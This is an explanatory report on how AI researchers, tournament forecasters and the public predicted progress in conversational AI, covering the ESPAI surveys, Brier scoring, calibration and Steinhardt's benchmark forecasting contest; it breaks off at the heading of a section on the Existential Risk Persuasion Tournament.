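# How Experts and the Public Forecast Conversational AI, How Fast They Adapted, and What Their Errors Say About Timelines

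## What was forecast, what arrived, and how a forecast is judged

A conversational system is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. Before such systems arrived, AI researchers, trained forecasters, psychologists and the general public all had expectations about them, and about when machines would later match people at every task. Some of them wrote down dates and probabilities, which make it possible to check who was wrong, in which direction and by how much, and how quickly each group changed its mind.

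### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). That was ten times as many as any earlier model of the same general type, but the larger change was in how people gave it tasks. Earlier systems had to be retrained on thousands of labelled examples for each new task. With GPT-3, a person typed an instruction, sometimes followed by ten to a hundred worked examples, and the model continued the text with its parameters unchanged. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it got 64.3% right from an instruction alone and 71.2% with examples, then the best result for any system answering from memory. It did poorly on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Two and a half years before ChatGPT,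 people already had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from human ones.

Google's PaLM followed in April 2022. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a June 2023 essay on the record of AI forecasts, describes PaLM as no more advanced in design than GPT-3 but better because it was trained on more powerful computers. PaLM's results supported the "scaling laws", patterns that link a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. This mattered to forecasters because it suggested that money alone could buy further progress.

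ChatGPT was less new than its reception suggests. OpenAI (2022) built it from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year, most of a year before ChatGPT's release. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative answers from the model. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model that scored answers, and used those scores to adjust the first. The result could take follow-up questions and admit mistakes, and anyone could try it for free. On the day of release, MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is OpenAI's latest fix for GPT-3* (2022) treated it as a spin-off, while the excitement was about the still unannounced GPT-4.

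In late 2026 conversational systems write working software, prove new mathematical theorems and produce pictures and music, and hundreds of millions of people use them every week. Few people predicted this even five years ago, according to the latest report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running expert review summarised by Smith (2026). That is probably true of people in general, but whether it is true of people who forecast regularly depends on who they were and exactly what they were asked.

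### Whose expectations

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Grace, Stewart and colleagues, who ran the 2023 round, caution in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack any skill or experience in forecasting.

Trained forecasters assign probabilities to questions that events will settle, and they are scored on the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) credits a 2011 to 2015 tournament sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA with showing that scoring can identify people who do substantially better than the baselines. The best of them are called "superforecasters". Their record comes mostly from questions that resolve within months or a few years, so it is unclear how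 well it carries over to forecasts about a technology decades away.

Psychologists and cognitive scientists study the human abilities that the machines are supposed to match. Their expectations survive mainly as written arguments, with an occasional bet, and these are harder to score than numerical forecasts. The public's expectations are recorded in polls. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel that now collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The groups also overlap. One forecaster Alexander quotes from Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, worked for OpenAI.

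### Dates, probabilities and intervals

The most quoted kind of forecast is a median year, the date by which the forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of having happened. A median of 2047 does not mean that the forecaster expects the event in 2047, and it does not specify how likely they think the event is in 2030 or in 2100.

Surveys word timeline questions in two ways. One wording asks for the year by which an event has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened, and the other asks for the chance that it will have happened within, say, 10, 20 or 50 years. A person with a settled opinion should give matching answers. Grace and colleagues put the two wordings to different random halves of their sample, asking about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who named years put a 50%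 chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which wording is more accurate. The published figure gives them equal weight. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, average the curves, and find the year at which the average reaches 50%. A "researchers' median" therefore depends partly on method, and a shift of a few years between two surveys means little unless the method stayed the same.

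Judging median forecasts takes many events, because a single event can come early or late even if its median was good. Over a long list, about half the events should arrive before their median dates and half after. Checking too soon biases the result. If an event's median is 2026 and the check takes place in 2023, the event has either happened early or not happened yet, so it cannot count as late. A list full of such events will seem to show that forecasters were too cautious, whether or not they were.

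A probability by a date ("10% by the end of 2025") permits a more exact score. The usual one comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by stating something other than what they believed. In its common modern form the Brier score is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gave 10% to an event that then happened scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. One who said 50% scores 0.25, and would have scored 0.25 had the event failed to happen. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for both outcomes, so its scores are twice as large.)

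Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q and states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q.

A Brier score means little unless we know how often the forecast events happened. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), a collection of workshop material, includes a talk by Ben Goldhaber of Metaculus on a tournament of AI questions that ran from December 2018 to December 2019. The collection reports an average community score of 0.146 and calls it notably better than an uninformed forecaster's. That score beats the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. But if only one in ten of the events had happened, answering 10% to every question would have given an average of 0.09. Many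 of the questions were also still unresolved, and those that resolve first may not resemble the rest.

When forecasting a quantity, such as the best model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), a forecaster can give an interval. A 90% interval should contain the result nine times out of ten. Very wide intervals would easily pass that check, so a fair scoring rule penalizes width as well as misses. For a 90% interval, one standard rule sets the penalty at the width plus twenty times the distance by which the result falls outside. If the benchmark result is 75%, an interval of 40% to 60% receives a penalty of 20 + 20 × 15 = 320, while an interval of 20% to 80% receives 60. If the result is 50%, the narrow interval receives 20 and the wide one still receives 60.

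Forecast intervals can miss because of limits set by the forecasting platform. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned benchmark forecasts in 2021 through a prediction platform called Hypermind. Steinhardt (2023) recalls in *AI forecasting two years in* that the results after one year lay in the far right tail of the forecasts. A participant commenting on *AI forecasting one year in* pointed out that the platform capped how spread out a forecast could be. The participant gave a 40% chance that, without the cap, the 90% interval would have included the result on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. But they were 90% sure that the result on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model reached 50.3%, would still have been above the 95th percentile. The cap may therefore explain the miss on MMLU but is unlikely to explain the one on MATH.

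### What a single miss shows

Calibration is how closely the probabilities stated in a set of forecasts match how often the events happen. Brier gives an early example, a series of 85 rain forecasts. When the stated chance was below 20%, rain fell 7% of the time, which is about right. When it was 80% or more, rain fell only half the time. The forecasters could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but they greatly overestimated the chance of rain when they thought it very likely.

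A 10% forecast can be correct even if the event happens, since such events should happen one time in ten. Over ten such forecasts, the scores would be 0.81 once and 0.01 nine times, an average of 0.09, much better than the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. Someone who makes twenty independent, perfectly calibrated forecasts at 10% has about an 88% chance of seeing at least one of the events occur, so a critic looking for a miss will usually find one. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts were close to the outcome on four benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, the cybersecurity test Cybench, so judging the group by Cybench alone would be misleading.

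A missed forecast is still evidence, because when an event happens that one forecaster put at 10% and another at 50%, it favours the second by a factor of five. Over several misses in the same direction, these factors multiply and grow quickly, but only if the misses are independent. In AI they often are not. Alexander had judges decide which milestones on the researchers' list had been reached, and they ruled that ChatGPT alone satisfied five. A forecaster who missed all five had in effect made one error, missing the arrival of a capable general-purpose system, and it was counted five times.

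Forecasts of human-level AI are even harder to judge, because it will arrive at most once and has not arrived yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that nobody can be calibrated on it directly. The best available substitute is a forecaster's record on questions that resolve sooner, ideally in six to 24 months, together with an argument that skill on those questions carries over to human-level AI.

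### What "adaptation" can mean

The claim that people adapted quickly to conversational systems may mean that they revised their forecasts, so that someone who expected human-level AI in 2060 now expects it in 2045. Repeated, dated forecasts measure this. The claim may instead mean that people stopped being surprised. Responses to almost anything weaken with repetition, which psychologists call habituation, and showing it would require ratings of surprise or interest over time. Or the claim may mean that people came to demand more of the machine, so that an answer that delighted them in 2022 irritates them in 2024. Detecting this requires earlier and later judgments of a system that has not changed.

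These changes need not happen together. Alexander recalls the press calling ChatGPT "shocking" and "mind-blowing", yet the Metaculus estimate for general AI barely moved when it was released. The estimate had already fallen steeply around April 2022, after PaLM. A person can also use a chatbot every day and find it unremarkable without reconsidering a belief that human-level AI is a century away.

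Changing definitions can also distort forecasts. If "human level" comes to mean something harder each year, the expected date may stay the same even as the machines improve. A lower bar can also bring the date forward. When Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, moved her estimate for transformative AI from 2052 to 2040, one of her four stated reasons was a lower bar for what would count. Surveys that repeat a fixed definition word for word are therefore more useful than those that let respondents supply their own.

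### Before 2022, and 2022 before ChatGPT

It is tempting to put every forecast made before 30 November 2022 into one pile labelled "before". The dates argue against it.

| Date | Systems | Forecasts collected |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | | First ESPAI |
| Late 2019 | | Survey by Zhang and colleagues |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | |
| Early 2022 | GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT finishes training | |
| April 2022 | PaLM | |
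| 12 June to 3 August 2022 | | Second ESPAI |
| June to October 2022 | | Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | |

A forecast should be dated by when people answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) was published in June 2022, but its respondents answered in 2019 and had not seen GPT-3. The researchers who answered AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that summer could have read about both GPT-3 and PaLM. So could the 169 superforecasters and domain experts in the XPT, which ran from June to October, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

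The same answer can also look better or worse depending on when it was given. Alexander imagines a respondent for whom "six years" is just the polite thing to say about a hard but possible problem. This person would forecast 2022 if asked in 2016 and 2028 if asked in 2022. If the event comes in 2023, the first forecast seems prescient and the second foolish, though the respondent put no more thought into one than the other.

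By the summer of 2022, part of what people were forecasting had already happened. The ESPAI list still included playing poker well enough to win the World Series, which Alexander's judges considered done in 2019, and the median forecast in 2022 was 2027. Grace and colleagues define a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year. By that standard, whatever ChatGPT could do in November was already feasible during the survey, since OpenAI had the underlying model. Unlike the researchers who were wrong in 2016 about future progress, many of those who were wrong in 2022 had misjudged what was already feasible. A closer look at what the laboratories had would have helped them more than a better theory of technological progress.

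## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

AI researchers have produced the longest run of dated forecasts about AI, because AI Impacts has asked them nearly the same questions four times since 2016. The 2016 forecasts now look accurate on many points and the 2022 forecasts look badly wrong, even though the two groups gave much the same answers. It is therefore doubtful that the 2016 group knew as much as its record suggests.

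### Who answered

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences to take its surveys. In 2016 and 2022 it drew from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and the number of respondents almost quadrupled.

| Survey | When people answered | Who received an invitation | Answers | Response rate |
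|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues | September to October 2019 | Authors at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML, plus people from the 2016 round | 524 | 17% |
| ESPAI 2022 | June to August 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% |

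The 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress*, is separate from the ESPAI series. Zhang and colleagues contacted people who had answered in 2016 as well as new ones, so it is possible to check whether the same individuals had changed their minds. They also defined human-level AI more loosely, as the point at which machines can do "every or almost every task" that people can do now. This definition does not require machines to do every task or to be cheaper than workers, so the 2019 dates are not directly comparable with those from 2016 and 2022.

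ESPAI does not track the same people from round to round. Only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016, according to Alexander, so a shift between rounds could come from a change in who replied. Grace and colleagues checked this for 2023, when the survey invited a wider pool of researchers, and found that respondents from the two original conferences held opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

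Low response rates are a more general worry. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists, as one weakness of expert surveys, that they may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace and colleagues paid respondents and kept hints about the subject out of the invitation, so that people with strong views on AI's future would have no special reason to accept. They compared the groups that replied with those that did not and found no large distortion. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods cites a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had 53% more respondents than the 2023 ESPAI but a response rate of only 4%.

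AI Impacts published the 2024 round in September 2026, about 21 months after people had answered. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports that invitations went to 19,874 email addresses and that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names. So the people who work with the strongest unreleased models are the most likely to be missing. If they expect faster progress than their academic colleagues, as the heads of their companies do, the published dates are somewhat later than the field as a whole expected. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the AI Impacts report on this round, calls it the largest of its kind at the time, although the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

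### The wording of the questions

Most of the questions concern particular tasks. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, and each respondent estimated when AI would be able to do four of them, which produced about 250 answers per task. AI Impacts kept old tasks on the list even when AI already seemed able to do them, so that the surveys would stay comparable.

Two further questions concern the end point. The one about HLMI asks respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. It also asks them to "think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI would have arrived even if no employer had yet bought the machines, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

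The other question is about occupations. AI Impacts (2022) defined full automation of labour in that year's questionnaire as the point when, for any occupation, somebody could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Before answering, respondents estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would become fully automatable. They also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become so, and estimated a date for it.

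### Eight milestones

The table sets the 2016 and 2022 medians for eight of the milestones beside the year in which AI reached each one.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code, such as the quicksort algorithm | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, with web access | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
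| Give good answers to questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | After June 2023, by 2026 |
| Prove theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

The medians and the first six dates come from Alexander's 2023 essay. The dates are judgments and are probably late, because they mark public achievements, which come after a task becomes feasible in the survey's sense. Alexander dates the history essay to 2023, for example, but it was feasible by 2022. The 2016 median for it, 2023, was therefore at least a year too late, which is still very good for a seven-year forecast.

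Both mathematical milestones, publishable theorems and the Putnam, were open when Alexander wrote. The Putnam is an annual contest for undergraduates in North America, with problems that most entrants fail to solve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that by September 2026 AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and that it seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, open questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. These results put publishable theorems in 2026 at the latest and make it hard to believe that the Putnam was still out of reach.

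### Alexander's grading

Alexander checked all 32 milestones that appeared in both rounds. For the 2016 survey, he found that six had arrived earlier than the median forecast and six were late. The late ones include milestones that AI had still not reached after the forecast date, such as folding laundry as well as the best humans, which respondents had expected by the middle of 2021. He saw no general tendency towards optimism or pessimism. Respondents had also given the years by which they were 10% and 90% sure AI would reach each milestone, and by Alexander's count only one milestone fell outside that range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the mobile game Angry Birds by 2023, and it had not.

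His count of late milestones is a little generous to the researchers. By his own table, seven or eight were late, depending on whether an arrival in 2021 counts as later than a median of 2020.5. That would mean the 2016 panel leaned slightly towards expecting milestones too early, though with so few cases the difference from an even split means little.

Alexander could grade nine of the 2022 panel's milestone forecasts, and all nine milestones arrived earlier than predicted. The respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving that early.

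Part of that result comes from checking too soon. The earliest median forecast in the 2022 round was 2024 (again for Angry Birds), so no other split was possible in June 2023.

The eight extreme misses are harder to excuse. If each of the 32 milestones had a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2023, about three would have arrived. Eight is well above that, even allowing for ChatGPT accounting for several at once. The true number may be higher, since Alexander's two tables differ slightly. He counts transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video as reached when he grades the 2016 panel but as unreached when he grades the 2022 one. With both counted as reached, the 2022 panel was too slow on eleven out of eleven.

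The respondents were also wrong about the recent past, and not only about poker. AI systems had sorted images into new categories and written quicksort in Python in 2021, but the respondents forecast both for 2025. One defence is that the questions misled them, because a researcher who sees an apparently solved problem on a list of future milestones may assume the question means something harder and give a later date.

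Alexander tests this defence with the five milestones that ChatGPT was the first to meet. Nobody had publicly reached them in the summer of 2022, so they were reasonable things to ask about. The respondents put them four to ten years away, about as far off as the other milestones, but ChatGPT came out within four months of the survey's close. This answers the defence fairly well, because the trick-question effect may have added a year or two to the poker forecast but cannot explain why researchers also misdated milestones that nobody had publicly reached.

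The 2022 respondents were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would reach the milestones. Alexander finds a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and actual orders, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. This matters because a panel can be wrong about the overall pace and still be useful if it gets the order right.

### Does the date stay put or recede?

Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years instead of working out a date, like the imagined respondent who gives "six years" as the polite answer in any year. The idea goes back to the writer Charles Platt, who noticed that forecasts of transformative AI tend to put it about 30 years away whenever they are made. Thirty years is near enough to interest the audience but too far off for anyone to ask which current line of research will get there, and the forecaster will usually have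 retired by then.

Because AI Impacts repeated its questions word for word, its surveys can be used to test for this habit. Subtracting the 2016 median date for a milestone from the 2022 median gives zero if respondents in both years had the same date in mind, and six if they chose the same distance both times, because six years had passed. A negative result means that the forecast date moved earlier. The median for the history essay moved from 2023 to 2025, a difference of two years. The difference for poker was eight years, so respondents in 2022 placed it further away than respondents in 2016 had, although a program had reached the milestone three years earlier.

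Across the 32 milestones, the median change in forecast date was a delay of three years, halfway between a date that stays fixed and one that recedes as fast as time passes. The mean delay was only about one year, because the dates for three milestones moved much earlier: publishable theorems by 29 years, the Putnam by 24 and a best-selling novel by 14. Without those three, the mean delay is 3.3 years.

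A shift of three probably understates researchers' tendency to keep their forecasts a constant distance in the future. Researchers should revise their dates when news arrives, and the news between 2016 and 2022, including GPT-3 and PaLM, was mostly good. That should have moved dates earlier, giving shifts below zero, but most dates moved later.

The medians support the same conclusion, since many fell a round number of years ahead. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were 2026, ten years ahead. In 2022, 16 were 2027, five years ahead, and another six were 2032. People often answer hard questions with round numbers, which is fine in itself, but in 2022 the same five-year median covered folding laundry, translating as well as a fluent amateur, winning at poker and matching the best Putnam contestants. The 2022 median for the Putnam turned out to be close, but this is weak evidence of insight because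 five years was the most common median.

This also suggests why the 2016 panel did well. In 2016, ten years was a reasonable guess for many language tasks, and AI reached several of them a few years sooner. Similar guesses in 2022 were far too long, because AI could already do some of the tasks or was months away from doing them.

### Mathematics

Researchers' forecasts were furthest off on mathematics. In 2016 they expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 50 years, and in 2022 they expected it in 15. VentureBeat reported the 2023 figure as 22 years, or about 2045. The increase may be due to method, since Alexander used the respondents' median answers, while Grace and colleagues averaged fitted curves. AI proved publishable theorems by 2026, about two decades earlier than the 2023 forecast.

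Forecasts for solving a long-standing open problem, "such as a Millennium Prize problem", followed the same pattern. In 2023 the forecast was 27 years, or about 2050. Fourteen months later, in December 2024, the median was about 2054, according to Todd. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

A median forecast of 2054 does not rule out 2026. A forecaster who put the 50% point at 2054, and thought the event had the same chance of happening in any year if it had not happened already, would have given it about a 4% chance of happening in the 21 months after December 2024. Events with a 4% chance do happen, but the researchers' forecasts were also too late for the hundreds of other open problems and for publishable theorems. As with ChatGPT's five milestones, a single advance, here in mathematical reasoning, would produce all of these results, and the researchers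 failed to foresee it.

The surveyed researchers also expected mathematics to be one of the last things AI would master. Grace and colleagues note that their 2023 respondents expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem. Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, made a similar mistake and gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027, partly because he suspected a gap between the hard problems in benchmarks, which have known answers, and problems that need a new idea. This suspicion was reasonable in 2025 and explains why rapid gains on benchmarks did not change more people's minds, but if there was such a gap, AI crossed it within about a year.

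### The date for human-level AI

The 50% dates for the two end points get the most attention. "Years left" counts from the survey year.

| Round | HLMI | Years left | Full automation of labour | Years left | Gap between the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 142 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 | 56 |

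Published dates for the 2022 HLMI forecast differ by a year. AI Impacts first gave the forecast as 36.6 years from the time of the survey, which Grace (2022) rounded to 37 years, or 2059, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* The later journal article by Grace and colleagues gives 2060, and so describes the 2023 date as 13 years earlier. But it also gives the 2022 forecast as 37 years, which implies 2059, the date Portfolio gives for 2022 in its account of the newest round. Counting 36.6 years from the middle of the 2022 survey gives early 2059. The 2060 date is probably due to rounding, and the forecast date moved about 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

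Between 2016 and 2024, the time researchers expected to pass before general AI fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight of those years passed between the surveys, and the other 19 came from researchers moving their expected date earlier. That date moved only 2 years earlier between 2016 and the summer of 2022, then another 17 by 2024, with the first 12 of those coming in little more than a year. Metaculus forecasters, who were asked about a less demanding kind of general AI, also moved their median earlier, from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

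ChatGPT does not seem to have made researchers expect every AI milestone sooner. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 32 tasks between 2022 and 2023 and found that 21 dates had moved earlier and 11 later, with an average shift of one year. Of the 18 tasks they could compare with 2016, 15 had later dates in 2023, even though the forecast date for HLMI had moved 14 years closer.

Researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) did not move together with their forecasts for separate tasks, as they should have if researchers had based the HLMI date on the tasks. HLMI requires every task, so its date depends on the hardest ones, which could explain part of the mismatch. But the forecast date for proving publishable theorems came much closer between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI date barely changed. The HLMI date moved in 2023, when most task dates shifted only slightly.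 A change in the general mood about AI would explain this better than a recalculation from the task forecasts.

The researchers also disagreed far more than a single date suggests. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the raw answers from 2023. Among the respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, the median was 20 years ahead, but about one in seven said seven years or less and about one in seven said 50 or more. Grace and colleagues published a narrower uncertainty band around their 2023 average than around the 2022 one, but they point out that this came from the larger sample, not from closer agreement among respondents.

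### Tasks or occupations

In all four rounds, researchers forecast that full automation of labour would arrive 56 to 105 years after HLMI, which is the strangest result in the series. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation of labour should therefore arrive no later than HLMI.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts differ, but they mention differences between the questions that may have mattered. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed, so those who answered about occupations may have allowed for wars and other setbacks. The occupation question also came after a series of questions about particular jobs. Someone who has just thought about surgeons and then tried to name the last job that machines will master has a specific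 obstacle in mind, while someone asked about "every task" may not picture one. This second explanation seems more likely, because fear of wars would have to be very strong to add 56 years or more.

The effect adds to the gap between people who name a year and people who give a probability. Adamczewski's raw figures for 2023 make it possible to see both together:

| | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance by a fixed time |
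|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 years ahead | 50% within 40 years |
| Full automation of labour | 70 years ahead | 10% within 50 years |

In the same survey, in the same month, the median researcher expected machines to match people at everything in about 20 years, about 40 years, 70 years, or well over 50 years, depending on the question. AI Impacts assigns the versions at random, so differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the spread.

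Respondents form answers like these when asked, rather than recalling a settled belief. Alexander compares them with a 2010 American poll in which more people supported letting "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". The wording moved people who had not made up their minds, not those committed to either side, and most researchers seem to be undecided about human-level AI. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Grace and colleagues reasonably cite this figure as evidence that enthusiasts had not flooded the survey. It also means that the great majority were making an estimate they had seldom made before.

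Another result from the same survey supports the earlier dates. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, and extended that rate into the future. The median was 19 years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. But the calculation treats each area separately, so it leaves out whatever would be needed to combine them. It also assumes a constant rate of progress, though most respondents thought that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first.

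Adamczewski addresses the gap by combining the answers to both questions. He also uses the median respondent instead of the average curve, and arrives at 2073 for the 2023 survey, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He is unsure that the median is the better choice. Combining the questions matters more than that choice, because journalists and others have reported the HLMI date, 2047, far more often than the later date for occupations, even though the two questions are nearly the same.

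The combined date averages the answers to two wordings, which is sensible only if the true date lies somewhere between those answers, and nothing guarantees that. If the list of occupations misled respondents, it would be better to drop that question, but nobody can yet tell whether it did.

Comparisons between rounds are more reliable, as long as the wording stays the same, because the wording should affect answers in much the same way each time. A change in the answers is then likely to reflect a change in opinion. Even so, between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date for HLMI moved two years earlier while the date for full automation of labour moved 28 years later, so the two questions gave conflicting evidence about whether researchers were becoming more confident about human-level AI. Between 2022 and the end of 2024, both dates moved earlier, HLMI by 17 years and full automation by 66.

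## Forecasting tournaments and scored panels

Most tournament forecasters expected far too little progress in language and mathematics, as did the researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys. Those researchers had little reason to think hard, since nobody scored their answers or paid them for being right, whereas tournaments pay for accuracy. If haste explained the poor forecasts of 2022, the tournament forecasters should have done much better.

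### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group asked forecasters on Hypermind to predict the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The 60 to 70 participants gave full probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their intervals as well as their central forecasts.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
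|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to cause mistakes) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

If the intervals had been well calibrated and the four questions independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. The forecasters underestimated language models but slightly overestimated image classifiers facing deliberately altered pictures, so they were not pessimistic about AI in general.

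The largest miss by far was on MATH. Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical and scientific text, scored 50.3% in results published on the day the question closed. The previous best score was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters' real error was to give almost no probability to a sudden jump. One reader of Steinhardt's results argued that they should have allowed for one, because researchers had tried very few models on MATH and scores on new benchmarks sometimes rise quickly. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication.

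The Hypermind forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prize money came to about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 per question, and Hypermind's cap on spread may have narrowed their intervals. But low pay and the cap cannot explain why Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, also underestimated progress on MATH. Steinhardt had paid the group about $2,500 to forecast performance in 2026, using software without the cap. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of that forecast, so Samotsvety had given only about a 25% chance that AI would do better than this by 2026.

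Hypermind's median forecast for the best score on MATH was 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt had expected less, and wrote in 2021 that the 2025 figure was surprisingly high. When the group first released MATH, at least one person told them the test was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. But the best system passed the 2025 forecast by June 2023, and by 2025 the best models scored about 97% on a subset of 500 problems.

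### The second round

Steinhardt registered personal forecasts for the next round on 17 July 2022, a little over two weeks after the Minerva result. By 30 June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both from GPT-4, OpenAI's successor to the models behind ChatGPT. The MATH result fell at Steinhardt's 41st percentile and the MMLU result at the 66th, so the MATH forecast was slightly too high and the MMLU forecast slightly too low. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were slightly more accurate.

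The Hypermind forecasters could revise their answers until 14 August, with Steinhardt's forecasts already public, but the MMLU result still landed far outside their distribution. Their median for MMLU in July was 72.5%, so they expected a year of research to achieve less than the 74.2% that Steinhardt estimated researchers could already get by combining two published methods. They did well on MATH, where their narrow distribution contained the result.

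A participant commenting on *AI forecasting two years in* thought that Hypermind's traders were less informed than others, and that the platform's display of current scores lowered ignorant forecasters' predictions. The participant had declined to answer the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. As with the models behind ChatGPT, the information that would have corrected the forecasts already existed, but only a few people had it.

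Steinhardt also published the reasoning behind the forecasts, so readers can see where it fell short. For MATH, Steinhardt listed half a dozen possible improvements, most worth a few points each, and thought it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points if some of them worked out. Most of them did, and the score rose by 19 points. Steinhardt had also forgotten that larger models usually train on more data, which also improves performance.

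In 2022 Steinhardt guessed that machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters, but in the second round, in 2023, the experts looked better than the generalists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* presents this as researchers improving their calibration by the second year, but the evidence for that is weak. The expert "forecasts" in the first round were remarks in hallway conversations, while those in the second were formal probabilities from different people, who had volunteered and could win a little money. Steinhardt thinks effort and self-selection explain much of the difference. The comparison also rests on only two benchmarks.

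### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

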